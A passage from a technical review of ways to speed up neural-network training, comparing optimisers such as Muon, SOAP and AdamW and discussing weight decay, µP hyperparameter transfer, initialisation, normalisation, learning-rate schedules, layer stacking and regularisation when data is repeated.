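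Optimisers that scale each weight's update separately sped up training by less than 1.2× on average compared with the tuned baseline. Matrix-based ones, including Muon and SOAP, gained about 1.3× in models up to 520 million parameters, with a maximum of 1.4×. At 1.2 billion parameters the gain was about 1.1×, no better than that of NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. After 193 billion tokens, the models trained with AdamW and Muon did about equally well on ten language benchmarks, averaging 67.15 and 66.98 respectively. A fit to the losses of 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

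The ranking of optimisers also changed during training and with the amount of data. Loss curves crossed as the learning rate decayed, sometimes more than once, so an optimiser that led halfway could finish behind. Muon was the best choice at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and a related method, Kron, overtook it at eight times.

The comparison also explains why Sophia failed to beat AdamW in *No Train No Gain*. Sophia's developers had tuned their baseline's learning rate properly. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW needs a much lower learning rate when the data is badly shuffled. Once the data was fully shuffled, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below half a billion parameters.

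### Whether the gain shrinks with model size

A few months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion with the same model shapes. It found a steady speedup of about 1.4× for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
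|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter in the speedup comparison | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Batch size | 0.4 million tokens or more | 0.12 million tokens |
| Settings for larger models | Sweeps up to 520M, then a fitted formula | Sweeps at 190M, then rules based on width |
| Muon's weight decay $\lambda$ in the larger models | Constant | Falls with width |
| Muon's speedup at the largest size | About 1.1× | About 1.4× |

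Weight decay is the most likely cause of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues found that the shrinkage per step, $\eta\lambda$, should fall as 1/width. For AdamW this happens almost automatically, because µP, a set of rules for scaling settings with model size, lowers AdamW's learning rate as 1/width. Muon's learning rate for square hidden matrices should stay the same at every width, so a constant $\lambda$ shrinks the weights of wide models too much. As their models grew from width 512 to 1,536, Wen and colleagues re-tuned only the learning rate for Muon, but for AdamW they also re-tuned the weight decay, warm-up and batch size. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, Muon's shrinkage in the widest model could have been up to three times too strong if the learning rate did not fall enough to compensate.

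In an ablation, Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate in the way that suits AdamW, and Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1×. A slightly wrong setting can wipe out an optimiser's whole advantage because loss changes very slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

The same sensitivity could also inflate the 1.4× speedup, if AdamW's settings were the ones slightly off. To check, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models. Neither change improved results for any of the four optimisers, which rules out large errors in those settings. They also expect their small batches to understate the gain, since matrix-based optimisers tend to do better with large batches. But they measured the speedup at only one ratio of data to parameters and,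 like Wen and colleagues, did not count the optimiser's own arithmetic.

The largest models in the two studies are about the same size. The results already differ at that size, and the predictions differ more for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues' fit predicts no speedup, while Qiu and colleagues' trend predicts a speedup of 1.4×. Training one model of that size with each optimiser would largely settle the question, provided that both optimisers had a full sweep of learning rate and weight decay and both runs reached the end of their schedules.

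The closest thing so far comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first comparison. The paper replaces weight decay with Hyperball, which rescales each weight matrix to its original size after every step. Transformers normalise their activations, so the size of a weight matrix has little direct effect on the output. It mainly affects training, because an update of a given length turns a large matrix through a smaller angle than a small one. Weight decay controls that angle indirectly, while Hyperball sets it through the learning rate.

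At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gave a speedup of about 1.1× over AdamW. Muon with Hyperball gave 1.2 to 1.3×, and its speedup grew with the length of training. When Muon with Hyperball and AdamW each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier prediction that a matrix-based optimiser would have lost its advantage by then. The comparison is not decisive, though, because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

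Changing the learning-rate schedule of ordinary Muon may achieve the same effect as Hyperball. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) traces Hyperball's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training, and reproduces it with such a change. Similarly, *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that tuning the product $\eta\lambda$ for ordinary Muon removed more than 90% of the benefit of Muon-SW, a variant that changes the weight decay. The remaining benefit grew with model size, but that trend rests on three sizes, the largest of which used only 15 million parameters per token.

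Qiu and colleagues seem right that much of the shrinkage to 1.1× came from the handling of weight decay. It is less certain that the gain stays at 1.4× in much larger models. The Hyperball result at 1.2 billion parameters, where training runs went up to eight times the Chinchilla amount, is below 1.4×.

### Why batch size changes the ranking

In a third comparison, Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models of 124 to 720 million parameters. At 720 million, with batches of about a million tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS gave the best results, ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix is the AdamW variant with a long-term gradient average, and MARS reduces the noise in AdamW's updates.

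In the smaller models, the optimisers' ranking depended on batch size. With 16,000 tokens per batch, MARS and two optimisers that use only the sign of an averaged gradient (Lion and Signum) did poorly. All three improved greatly with 131,000 tokens. Noise in the smaller batches would explain this, because even a little can flip the sign of a small gradient.

Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two studies to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with small batches, where extra averaging helps most. Batch size can't explain all of the disagreement, because the 720-million-parameter runs used large batches. For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which were partly carried over from smaller models. In their own sweeps, they found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked better.

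Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, tuning each separately at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo at 512,000 tokens and lost to it at 2 million, both times by less than 0.004.

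A simple model explains how such reversals can occur even with perfect tuning. Suppose the loss is a valley that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other, and that the gradient along the flat direction is noisy. Plain gradient descent must keep its learning rate low because of the steep direction, so it moves slowly along the flat one. Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so it moves quickly in both directions but magnifies the noise in the flat one. Small batches give many noisy steps, which is enough for gradient descent to reach the minimum, while the magnified noise hurts Newton's method. Large batches give a few accurate steps, so the speed of Newton's method matters more than the noise it adds. Dang and colleagues prove that the ranking can reverse even when both methods use their best learning rate and momentum.

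Muon and Shampoo enlarge weak directions for much the same reason as Newton's method, and have the same trade-off. In the worked example, raising the smaller singular value from 1 to match the larger value of 9 helps if that direction carries real information about the loss, but does harm if it is mostly noise.

### Evidence from larger models

In the largest published comparison, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The AdamW baseline used batches of 25 million tokens.

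With the same batch size, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-parameter model and had fewer loss spikes. Its advantage was less consistent when the finished models were tested. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 58.2 with Muon and 54.5 with AdamW on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 82.5 against 79.7 on mathematics, but its coding average was the same with both. The 72-billion-parameter model trained using Muon with doubled batches scored higher than the AdamW version in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

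These runs give no speedup factor. Khona and colleagues matched the average size of the updates rather than tuning each optimiser separately, which takes less compute but could favour one optimiser. The results show that Muon can still reach a lower loss at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than a thousand times as many as in the example run on GPT-2.

Muon's tolerance for large batches may matter as much for training time as its saving in tokens. AdamW got worse as batches grew, whereas Muon trained stably with batches two and three times the baseline's 25 million tokens. A lab with enough chips could double the batch size and finish in not much more than half the time. Muon's MMLU-Pro score on the smaller model did fall from 58.2 to 55.6 when the batch size tripled, but that still beat AdamW's score at the original batch size.

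Several developers of large models have already switched to Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes how developers first had to adapt Muon by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates, and how Kimi K2 used a more stable version called MuonClip. Adoption shows that Muon works at this scale and that these companies think it is worth the effort. It doesn't show how much time they saved, because measuring that would require training the same models with AdamW.

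### What to choose

Anyone who has inherited an AdamW recipe should sweep its learning rate and weight decay before replacing it. This needs no new code and may save more training time than a new optimiser would.

Muon is the best-supported choice for pretraining a transformer with batches of several hundred thousand tokens or more. It needs less memory than AdamW and can reasonably be expected to reduce the number of training tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. Jordan and colleagues report that it improved the NanoGPT speedrun record by 1.35×. They advise keeping the existing AdamW settings and tuning only Muon's learning rate, which is a sensible start at one model size, but the weight decay also has to change for a wider model.

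SOAP is worth trying when memory is plentiful and the model will train on eight or more times the Chinchilla amount of data. Shampoo, which won AlgoPerf's external-tuning competition, becomes more attractive with very large batches. AdamW remains a good choice for small batches, or when the training code can't easily gather whole matrices.

Plans to fine-tune a model can also affect the choice of optimiser. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. The title of *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* suggests the opposite, so a team that plans to fine-tune should compare the fine-tuned models as well as the pretraining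 losses.

Some signs of a bad choice appear early enough to act on:

- The loss spikes, or the size of the gradient oscillates. In Khona and colleagues' tests, the standard version of SOAP recovered from such oscillations in a model of 621 million parameters but diverged at 8 billion. The cause was out-of-date eigenvectors, and updating them at every step with the current gradient cured it.
- The best learning rate or weight decay is at the edge of the range that the sweep covered, so the true optimum may lie outside it.
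- The lead over AdamW narrows as the learning rate decays or as models grow, or longer steps cancel it. If the lead shrinks with model size, weight decay is the first thing to check before giving up on the optimiser.

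## Setting initial weights and hyperparameters

The gradients an optimiser uses at the start of training depend on the network's initial weights. If those weights are much too large or too small, a deep network may not learn at all. Settings that are only somewhat wrong are harder to notice, because the run still finishes but takes longer than necessary.

### The size of the starting weights

A layer computes each output as a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, where $n$ is the layer's fan-in:

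$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose the weights are random, independent of the inputs and zero on average. The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the inputs also average zero, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = n \times \mathrm{Var}(w) \times \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The typical size of the signal is the square root of its variance, so each layer multiplies it by a gain of $g = \sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)}$, and $L$ layers multiply it by $g^L$. Over 50 layers, a gain of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.5% of its original size, and a gain of 1.1 makes it about 117 times as large. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a similar product. Adam's scaling can compensate for small gradients, but not for numbers that overflow or round to zero.

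The remedy is to choose weights that give a gain of 1. In the forward direction this means $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1/n_{\text{in}}$. In the backward direction the number of outputs replaces the number of inputs, so the Glorot rule, which Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2010, uses the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

This derivation ignores the activation function between layers. The common ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which halves the average squared signal. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore doubled the variance:

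$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}}$$

For a square layer with 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.031 under the Glorot rule and 0.044 under the He rule. With ReLU, the Glorot rule multiplies the signal by about 0.71 at each layer, so it shrinks about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and 33,000-fold over 30. In He and colleagues' experiments, a 22-layer image classifier trained with either rule, though its error began to fall sooner with the He rule. A 30-layer network trained with the He rule but stalled with the Glorot rule. Networks that trained with both rules reached almost the same final accuracy. A 14-layer model, for example, had an error of 33.82% with the He rule and 33.90% with the Glorot rule.

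### Normalisation and residual connections

Good initial weights keep the signal in range only at the start, because training then changes the weights. Normalisation layers and residual connections help keep it in range throughout the run.

A normalisation layer subtracts the mean from a set of values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\hat x = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat x + \beta$$

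Batch normalisation computes the mean and variance of each feature across the examples in a batch. Layer normalisation, which is more common in transformers, computes them across the values of a single token. If the weights just before a normalisation layer double, the layer's output stays the same and the gradient for those weights halves. Overly large weights therefore disrupt training less, and the network can be trained at a higher learning rate.

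A residual connection adds a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input, so the signal grows by addition rather than multiplication. If the signal starts with a variance of 1 and each of 50 blocks adds an independent contribution with a variance of 1, its standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{51} \approx 7$. The gradient also has a direct path back to the early layers.

Batch normalisation produced one of the best-known speedups. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) trained variants of Google's image classifier Inception and counted the steps each needed to reach the original's best accuracy of 72.2%.

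| Network | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | – |
| With batch normalisation only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 2.3× |
| With other changes and a 5× learning rate | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 14× |
| With other changes and a 30× learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 11× |

Normalisation alone gave a 2.3× speedup. The rest came from the higher learning rate and several other changes, including weaker regularisation, faster learning-rate decay and better shuffling. The higher rate depended on normalisation, since the original network's weights overflowed at a learning rate of 0.0075.

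Nobody who starts from a current recipe can gain this 14× again, because ResNet-50 and GPT-2 already have normalisation layers and their usual learning rates depend on those layers. The figure is also for steps rather than time, and Bartoldson and colleagues' timings showed that normalisation makes each step longer.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Trying dozens of settings on a large model would require dozens of full training runs. Developers therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings, but these often fail on the large model if copied unchanged. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple network shifted by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

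The paper's solution is maximal update parametrisation (µP). The starting weights are unrelated to the inputs, so their contributions to a sum over $n$ inputs partly cancel, and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. An Adam update moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, in a direction that depends on the inputs, so the changes mostly add up and change the output in proportion to $n\eta$. In a model 16 times as wide, the same learning rate would change a hidden layer's output 16 times as much. µP keeps the change constant by dividing the rate by 16.

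For a model $m$ times as wide, the rules for Adam are:

| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Same | Same |
| Hidden layers | Divide by $m$ | Divide by $m$ |
| Output layer | Divide by $m^2$ | Divide by $m$ |

The usual parametrisation divides the output layer's variance only by $m$ and uses one learning rate for everything. A rate low enough for the hidden layers of a wide model is then too low for its embeddings.

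The main saving is in tuning. *Tensor Programs V* describes tuning hyperparameters on a 40-million-parameter model and using them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. For BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, a search on a 13-million-parameter model took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Copying settings to BERT-large without µP made training diverge.

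µP shortens the final run only if the settings would otherwise have been worse. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 with µP, against 1.731 with its published settings. The GPT-3 model reached 1.98, against 2.03 for a retrained baseline. By Qiu and colleagues' estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to 40% in compute, that gap could be worth about 50%. But the comparison isn't clean. The baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the µP model trained in 32-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, which normally makes each step slower.

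### Weight decay and the limits of µP

µP has spread widely. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several openly documented language models that used variants of it, and mention a similar in-house method for Llama 4. Their own experiments suggest that it works for a different reason than its theory says.

The theory assumes that updates align with a layer's inputs much more closely than the weights do, by a margin that grows with width. Kosson and colleagues measured both alignments in LLaMA-style language models and found that this holds only very early in training. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, updates must be the same size relative to the weights at every width for training to stay comparable. Under AdamW, that relative size settles at a value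 proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. When µP divides the learning rate by $m$, the weight decay must therefore be multiplied by $m$ to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant.

In their tests, the best learning rate carried over well with this correction and poorly without it. µP's lower learning rate for wide models then matters mainly at the start, where it acts like a longer warm-up. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it with an explicit longer warm-up. Applying µP to the learning rate without adjusting weight decay may therefore not be enough.

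### Depth, batch size and training length

µP's theory covers width, and later papers extend it to depth. They shrink what each block adds to the signal in a network of $L$ layers:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

With random weights, the blocks' contributions partly cancel, so $\alpha = 0.5$ is enough to keep their sum in range. During training, changes in different blocks can align and add up in proportion to $L$, which favours $\alpha = 1$ or a learning rate that falls with depth.

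*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that only $\alpha = 1$ let settings carry over reliably from 2 layers to 128, and named the resulting rules CompleteP. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than µP when each used its best model shape (a 1.13× gain). For a 179-layer model, it needed 34.4% less (1.52×). The larger gain applies only to someone who wants an unusually deep model, because µP handles those badly.

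Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding about $\alpha$ in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. With corrected rules, settings carried over with both values of $\alpha$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes the question as unsettled for every value except 1.

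Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give rules for AdamW when the batch or the training length changes:

- If the batch becomes 4 times as large and the number of tokens stays the same, double the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient.
- If training uses 4 times as many tokens with the same batch, halve both.

In both cases $\eta\lambda$ changes in inverse proportion to the number of steps. This may explain an apparent conflict between Kosson and colleagues, who keep $\eta\lambda$ constant as models widen, and Qiu and colleagues, who lower it but also train their larger models on more tokens.

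Other work adapts the rules to newer optimisers and architectures. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) modifies Muon so that its updates leave the largest singular value of each weight matrix unchanged. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers models that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which process text by updating a running summary.

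### Separate settings for each part of the network

If embeddings and hidden layers need different learning rates in a large model, they may in a small one too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned 79 settings of a 50-million-parameter model, including separate learning rates, weight decay and starting weights for each type of module. With the best settings shared across all modules, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss.

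The gain shrank when the settings were transferred to larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens the speedup was 27%, and the paper's main figure gives 1.32× at a slightly larger compute budget. Part of the gain may reflect unequal tuning, since the separate settings had a budget of 5,000 trials, while the shared ones had 2,048 and came from a coarse grid.

The search took 6,730 A100 chip-hours. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model once takes about 360 at 50% utilisation, so the search used nearly 19 times as many chip-hours as the run it improved. A 27% speedup cuts training time by 21%, which saves more time than the search took only if the original run would have needed at least about 32,000 chip-hours or if several runs share the settings. Stopping the search at 3,168 chip-hours, when it had found 99% of the gain, would halve that threshold. Tuning on a very small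 model can also give a slightly worse learning rate, as it did for a 483-million-parameter model when the rate was tuned at 58 million parameters rather than 136 million or more.

### Warm-up and decay

The best learning rate changes during a run, so training recipes use a schedule. Warm-up raises the rate from near zero over the first few hundred or thousand steps, because Adam's averages are initially based on few gradients and a large update can destabilize a network whose weights are still random. After warm-up, a high rate makes fast progress, but noise from the batches keeps the weights from settling. Decay then lowers the rate, which reduces the noise by making the steps smaller.

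Dey and colleagues raise the learning rate linearly over the first 10% of steps or 375 million tokens, whichever is shorter, and then lower it linearly to zero. For the example GPT-2 run, with 20,000 steps of half a million tokens each, the warm-up lasts 750 steps and the decay 19,250. Many other recipes use a cosine curve for the decay.

To find the best learning-rate decay directly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules on a 121-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Each schedule had up to 16 intervals and could hold or lower the learning rate after each one. They looked for the best schedule at five training lengths from 155 million to 1.24 billion tokens. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run, because the short run has to lower its rate earlier.

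Every other speedup in the recipe therefore affects the schedule. If a better optimiser reaches the target in 30% fewer steps, the decay has to finish 30% earlier too.

### Starting from a smaller trained model

A large model can start from the weights of a smaller trained one instead of random weights. The usual method is layer stacking, one of the methods Kaddour and colleagues tested. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues described an earlier form, in which another team trained an 8-layer image classifier and used its weights to start deeper ones. The team did this to get the deeper networks to train at all, and it took extra time.

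Stacking can save compute because the early steps train a shallower network. If a model spends the first quarter of its steps at half depth and still reaches the target in the same number of steps, it uses 12.5% less compute, a gain of 1.14×. For larger gains, stacking must also reduce the number of steps.

The speedup figure has to include the time spent training the small model. If that takes 10% as long as a normal run and the large model then needs 30% less training, the total is 80% of a normal run. The speedup is therefore 1.25×, rather than the 1.43× from the second stage alone. Someone who already has a suitable small model can fairly leave that time out.

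Kaddour and colleagues did include the shallow stage in their time budgets. Their T5 result is the best measured saving here, at about 2× in a 6-hour run on one GPU, but they found no saving after 24 hours.

Developers of much larger models also use stacking. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens and stacking copies of it to start the full model. In tests with 6 billion active parameters, the loss of a stacked model first rose, then fell faster than that of a randomly initialised one and ended lower, though a lower final loss doesn't by itself give a speedup. Training the small model takes little compute at this scale, since training at half depth on 50 billion tokens takes only 2.5% as much as training at full depth on a trillion.

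### Rescues, speedups and warning signs

A change that fixes a failing run has no meaningful speedup, because the baseline never reaches the target. With sigmoid activations, for example, Inception stayed at chance accuracy without batch normalisation and reached 69.8% with it. Fixing such a failure does not speed up a recipe that already works. For working language-model recipes, the measured gains are much smaller, such as 1.13× from depth scaling and about 1.3× from separate settings. The exception is a badly tuned learning rate, which Wen and colleagues found could make training take twice as long.

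| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss becomes infinite or undefined early on | Learning rate too high or warm-up too short | Lower the rate or lengthen warm-up |
| The loss barely moves and early layers have tiny gradients | Signal shrinks with depth | Measure the signal's size after each layer |
| The first loss is far above that of random guessing (10.8 for GPT-2) | Output weights too large | Reduce their starting variance |
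| The loss falls smoothly, but a run with twice the rate ends lower | Learning rate too low | Extend the sweep upwards |
| The loss is still falling steeply at the end | Decay too long for the run | Shorten the schedule to fit |
| The best learning rate shifts as the model widens | Settings don't scale correctly | Check µP and weight decay |

*Tensor Programs V* suggests a low-compute test for errors in a µP implementation. With the same settings, a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout training, apart from noise. If it does worse in a short run, the scaling is probably wrong.

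## Choosing regularisation and training data

In the last two sections, weight decay mattered mainly because its product with the learning rate controls the relative size of the updates. Its older purpose is regularisation, keeping a network from fitting its training examples too closely. How much regularisation a run needs depends on how often it repeats its data, so it makes sense to choose regularisation and training data together. The choice of data affects training time much more.

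### Overfitting

A network overfits when it learns features of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones, such as the exact wording of one web page. The usual sign is that training loss keeps falling while loss on held-out data levels off and then rises.

Overfitting comes mostly from repeating training data. If a model trains on each token only once, every batch is new to it, so the loss on a batch before the update is as fair a test of generalisation as the loss on held-out text. Memorising a page can lower the loss on later pages only if they have something in common with it.

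Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, use a formula from Lovelace and colleagues that makes this explicit. For a model with $N$ parameters that makes $R$ passes over $U$ different tokens, the predicted loss is

$$L = L_{\text{fresh}} + P\,(R-1)^{a}\,\frac{N^{b}}{U^{c}}$$

Here $L_{\text{fresh}}$ is the loss the model would reach on the same number of tokens without repetition, and $P$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants fitted to real runs. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of unique text. With a single pass, $R-1=0$ and the penalty is zero.

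### Weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and early stopping

Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so a weight stays large only if the gradients keep pushing it the same way. Common patterns in the data do this far more often than a quirk of a single page. Under AdamW, each step multiplies the remaining effect of an earlier update by $1-\eta\lambda$, so about 37% of it is left after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. That is 10,000 steps with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1.

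Dropout sets each value in a layer to zero with probability $p$ during training and divides the surviving values by $1-p$, which keeps the average the same:

$$h_i \leftarrow \frac{m_i\,h_i}{1-p}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dropout sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training, so that what the network learns is spread over many values instead of depending on any one. The finished model uses all the values. Dropout doesn't make training steps faster, because the chip normally multiplies the zeros like any other number.

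Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct token to 1. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers that target to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 equally over all the tokens in the vocabulary. This discourages extreme confidence, which is useful when some labels are wrong or the model has seen the examples many times.

Early stopping means measuring the held-out loss during training and keeping the model from the point where it was lowest. It is the only one of the four methods that directly shortens a run, but planning a shorter run would save the same time. It also works poorly with a learning-rate schedule, because a run that stops halfway never reaches the low learning rates at the end of the schedule. Once the best number of passes over the data is known, it is better to plan a run of that length.

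### Regularisation in a single pass

When a training run uses each token only once, regularisation methods have little overfitting to prevent, and most of them slow training down. Dropout, for example, makes the gradients noisier. Early stopping doesn't help because the held-out loss doesn't rise.

Label smoothing raises the loss that determines when a timed run ends. A model that has learned the smoothed targets perfectly assigns a probability of only about 0.9 to a token it could have predicted with certainty, which adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ to the loss on that token. The average increase is smaller, because most tokens are less predictable, but the optimiser comparisons were decided by differences in loss of around 0.01. Removing dropout or label smoothing from an inherited single-pass recipe is therefore worth trying.

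Weight decay is the exception because it controls how far each update rotates the weights, as the work on Hyperball and µP showed. When training makes a single pass over the data, it is best to treat weight decay as a second learning-rate setting and tune the two together. Setting it to zero because there is no overfitting would be a mistake.

Image classifiers are different, since they usually train on the same images dozens of times. Even there, improving another part of the training recipe can reduce the need for regularisation. Ioffe and Szegedy, for example, weakened it in their batch-normalised networks.

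### Training on repeated data

Developers of language models may soon have to repeat their data more often. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how good a model can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The baseline was the standard approach of making more passes over the data and using larger models, with weight decay at the usual 0.1. Both changes helped at first and then led to overfitting. Even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

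Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay. The two largest models needed a value of 3.2, about 30 times the usual one, and with this tuning the loss fell steadily as the models grew. They also built ensembles by training several models separately, with different starting weights and data order, and averaging their predictions. The members did best with about twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as a single model, so it helps if each one overfits a little.

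Kim and colleagues report data efficiency, meaning how many times more text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. A single regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 2.09×, and an ensemble of five such models reached 3.75×. The headline figures are extrapolations, with 2.29× for a single infinitely large model and 5.17× for an ensemble of infinitely many such models.

None of these figures is a speedup. Under the rule for ensembles, each of the five members makes 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, so together they process 16 billion tokens. A second headline figure, 17.5×, comes from continuing to train an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 on average, against 39.2 for ordinary training on 73 billion. But the 73-billion-token run used the original settings, and reducing the batch size alone raised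 the 4-billion-token baseline from 30.6 to 34.5, so part of the gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same question into a contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the lowest held-out loss wins. One track allows an hour on eight H100 chips, another allows 15 minutes, and a third has almost no limit. The starting entry already had a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout of 0.1. Q Labs found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion when regularisation was too weak, but did better with heavy weight decay. The first improvement, reshuffling the data before each pass, lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.376 and took no extra time.

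The contest measures data efficiency against nanochat, a simple public recipe by Karpathy. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives nanochat's loss for different amounts of fresh text, so the data saved can be compared with the work done. The paper's method, also called q0, saves many snapshots of a model during training, trains each one partly to imitate the one before, and averages their predictions. The equivalents in the first two rows below are interpolated from the published losses.

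| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Fresh tokens nanochat needs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1 pass | 3.802 | 0.23 billion | 0.1 billion |
| One model, 4 passes | 3.365 | 0.40 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Eight models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 1.00 billion | 25.6 billion |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 1.20 billion | 25.6 billion |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 1.29 billion | 96 billion |

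In the first row, the better recipe and larger model give a data efficiency of 2.3× before any repetition. Up to four passes, the number of tokens processed roughly matches the number of fresh tokens they replace. This fits earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found, according to Mandal and colleagues, that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes. After that, saving data takes far more processing. The last run cuts the data needed by a factor of 12.9 but processes 75 times as many tokens as nanochat would need. Its model is also large and runs ten of its layers five times for each token, so the gap in compute is probably even wider.

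The speedrun reaches a loss of 3.28 in 1.43 minutes with fresh text, while the best one-hour Slowrun entry in early March 2026 took 53 minutes on the same type of hardware to reach 3.295. The comparison is rough, as the two contests may not use the same held-out text.

The methods therefore save data but lengthen training wherever fresh text is available. They can still save time when there is no more text, because the right comparison is then with other ways of repeating it. q0 matched the eight-model ensemble with 56 passes instead of 256, a 4.6-fold reduction. Each pass takes longer, because the teaching snapshot's forward pass adds as much as a third to the arithmetic and the repeated layers are active from the start, but a large saving should remain.

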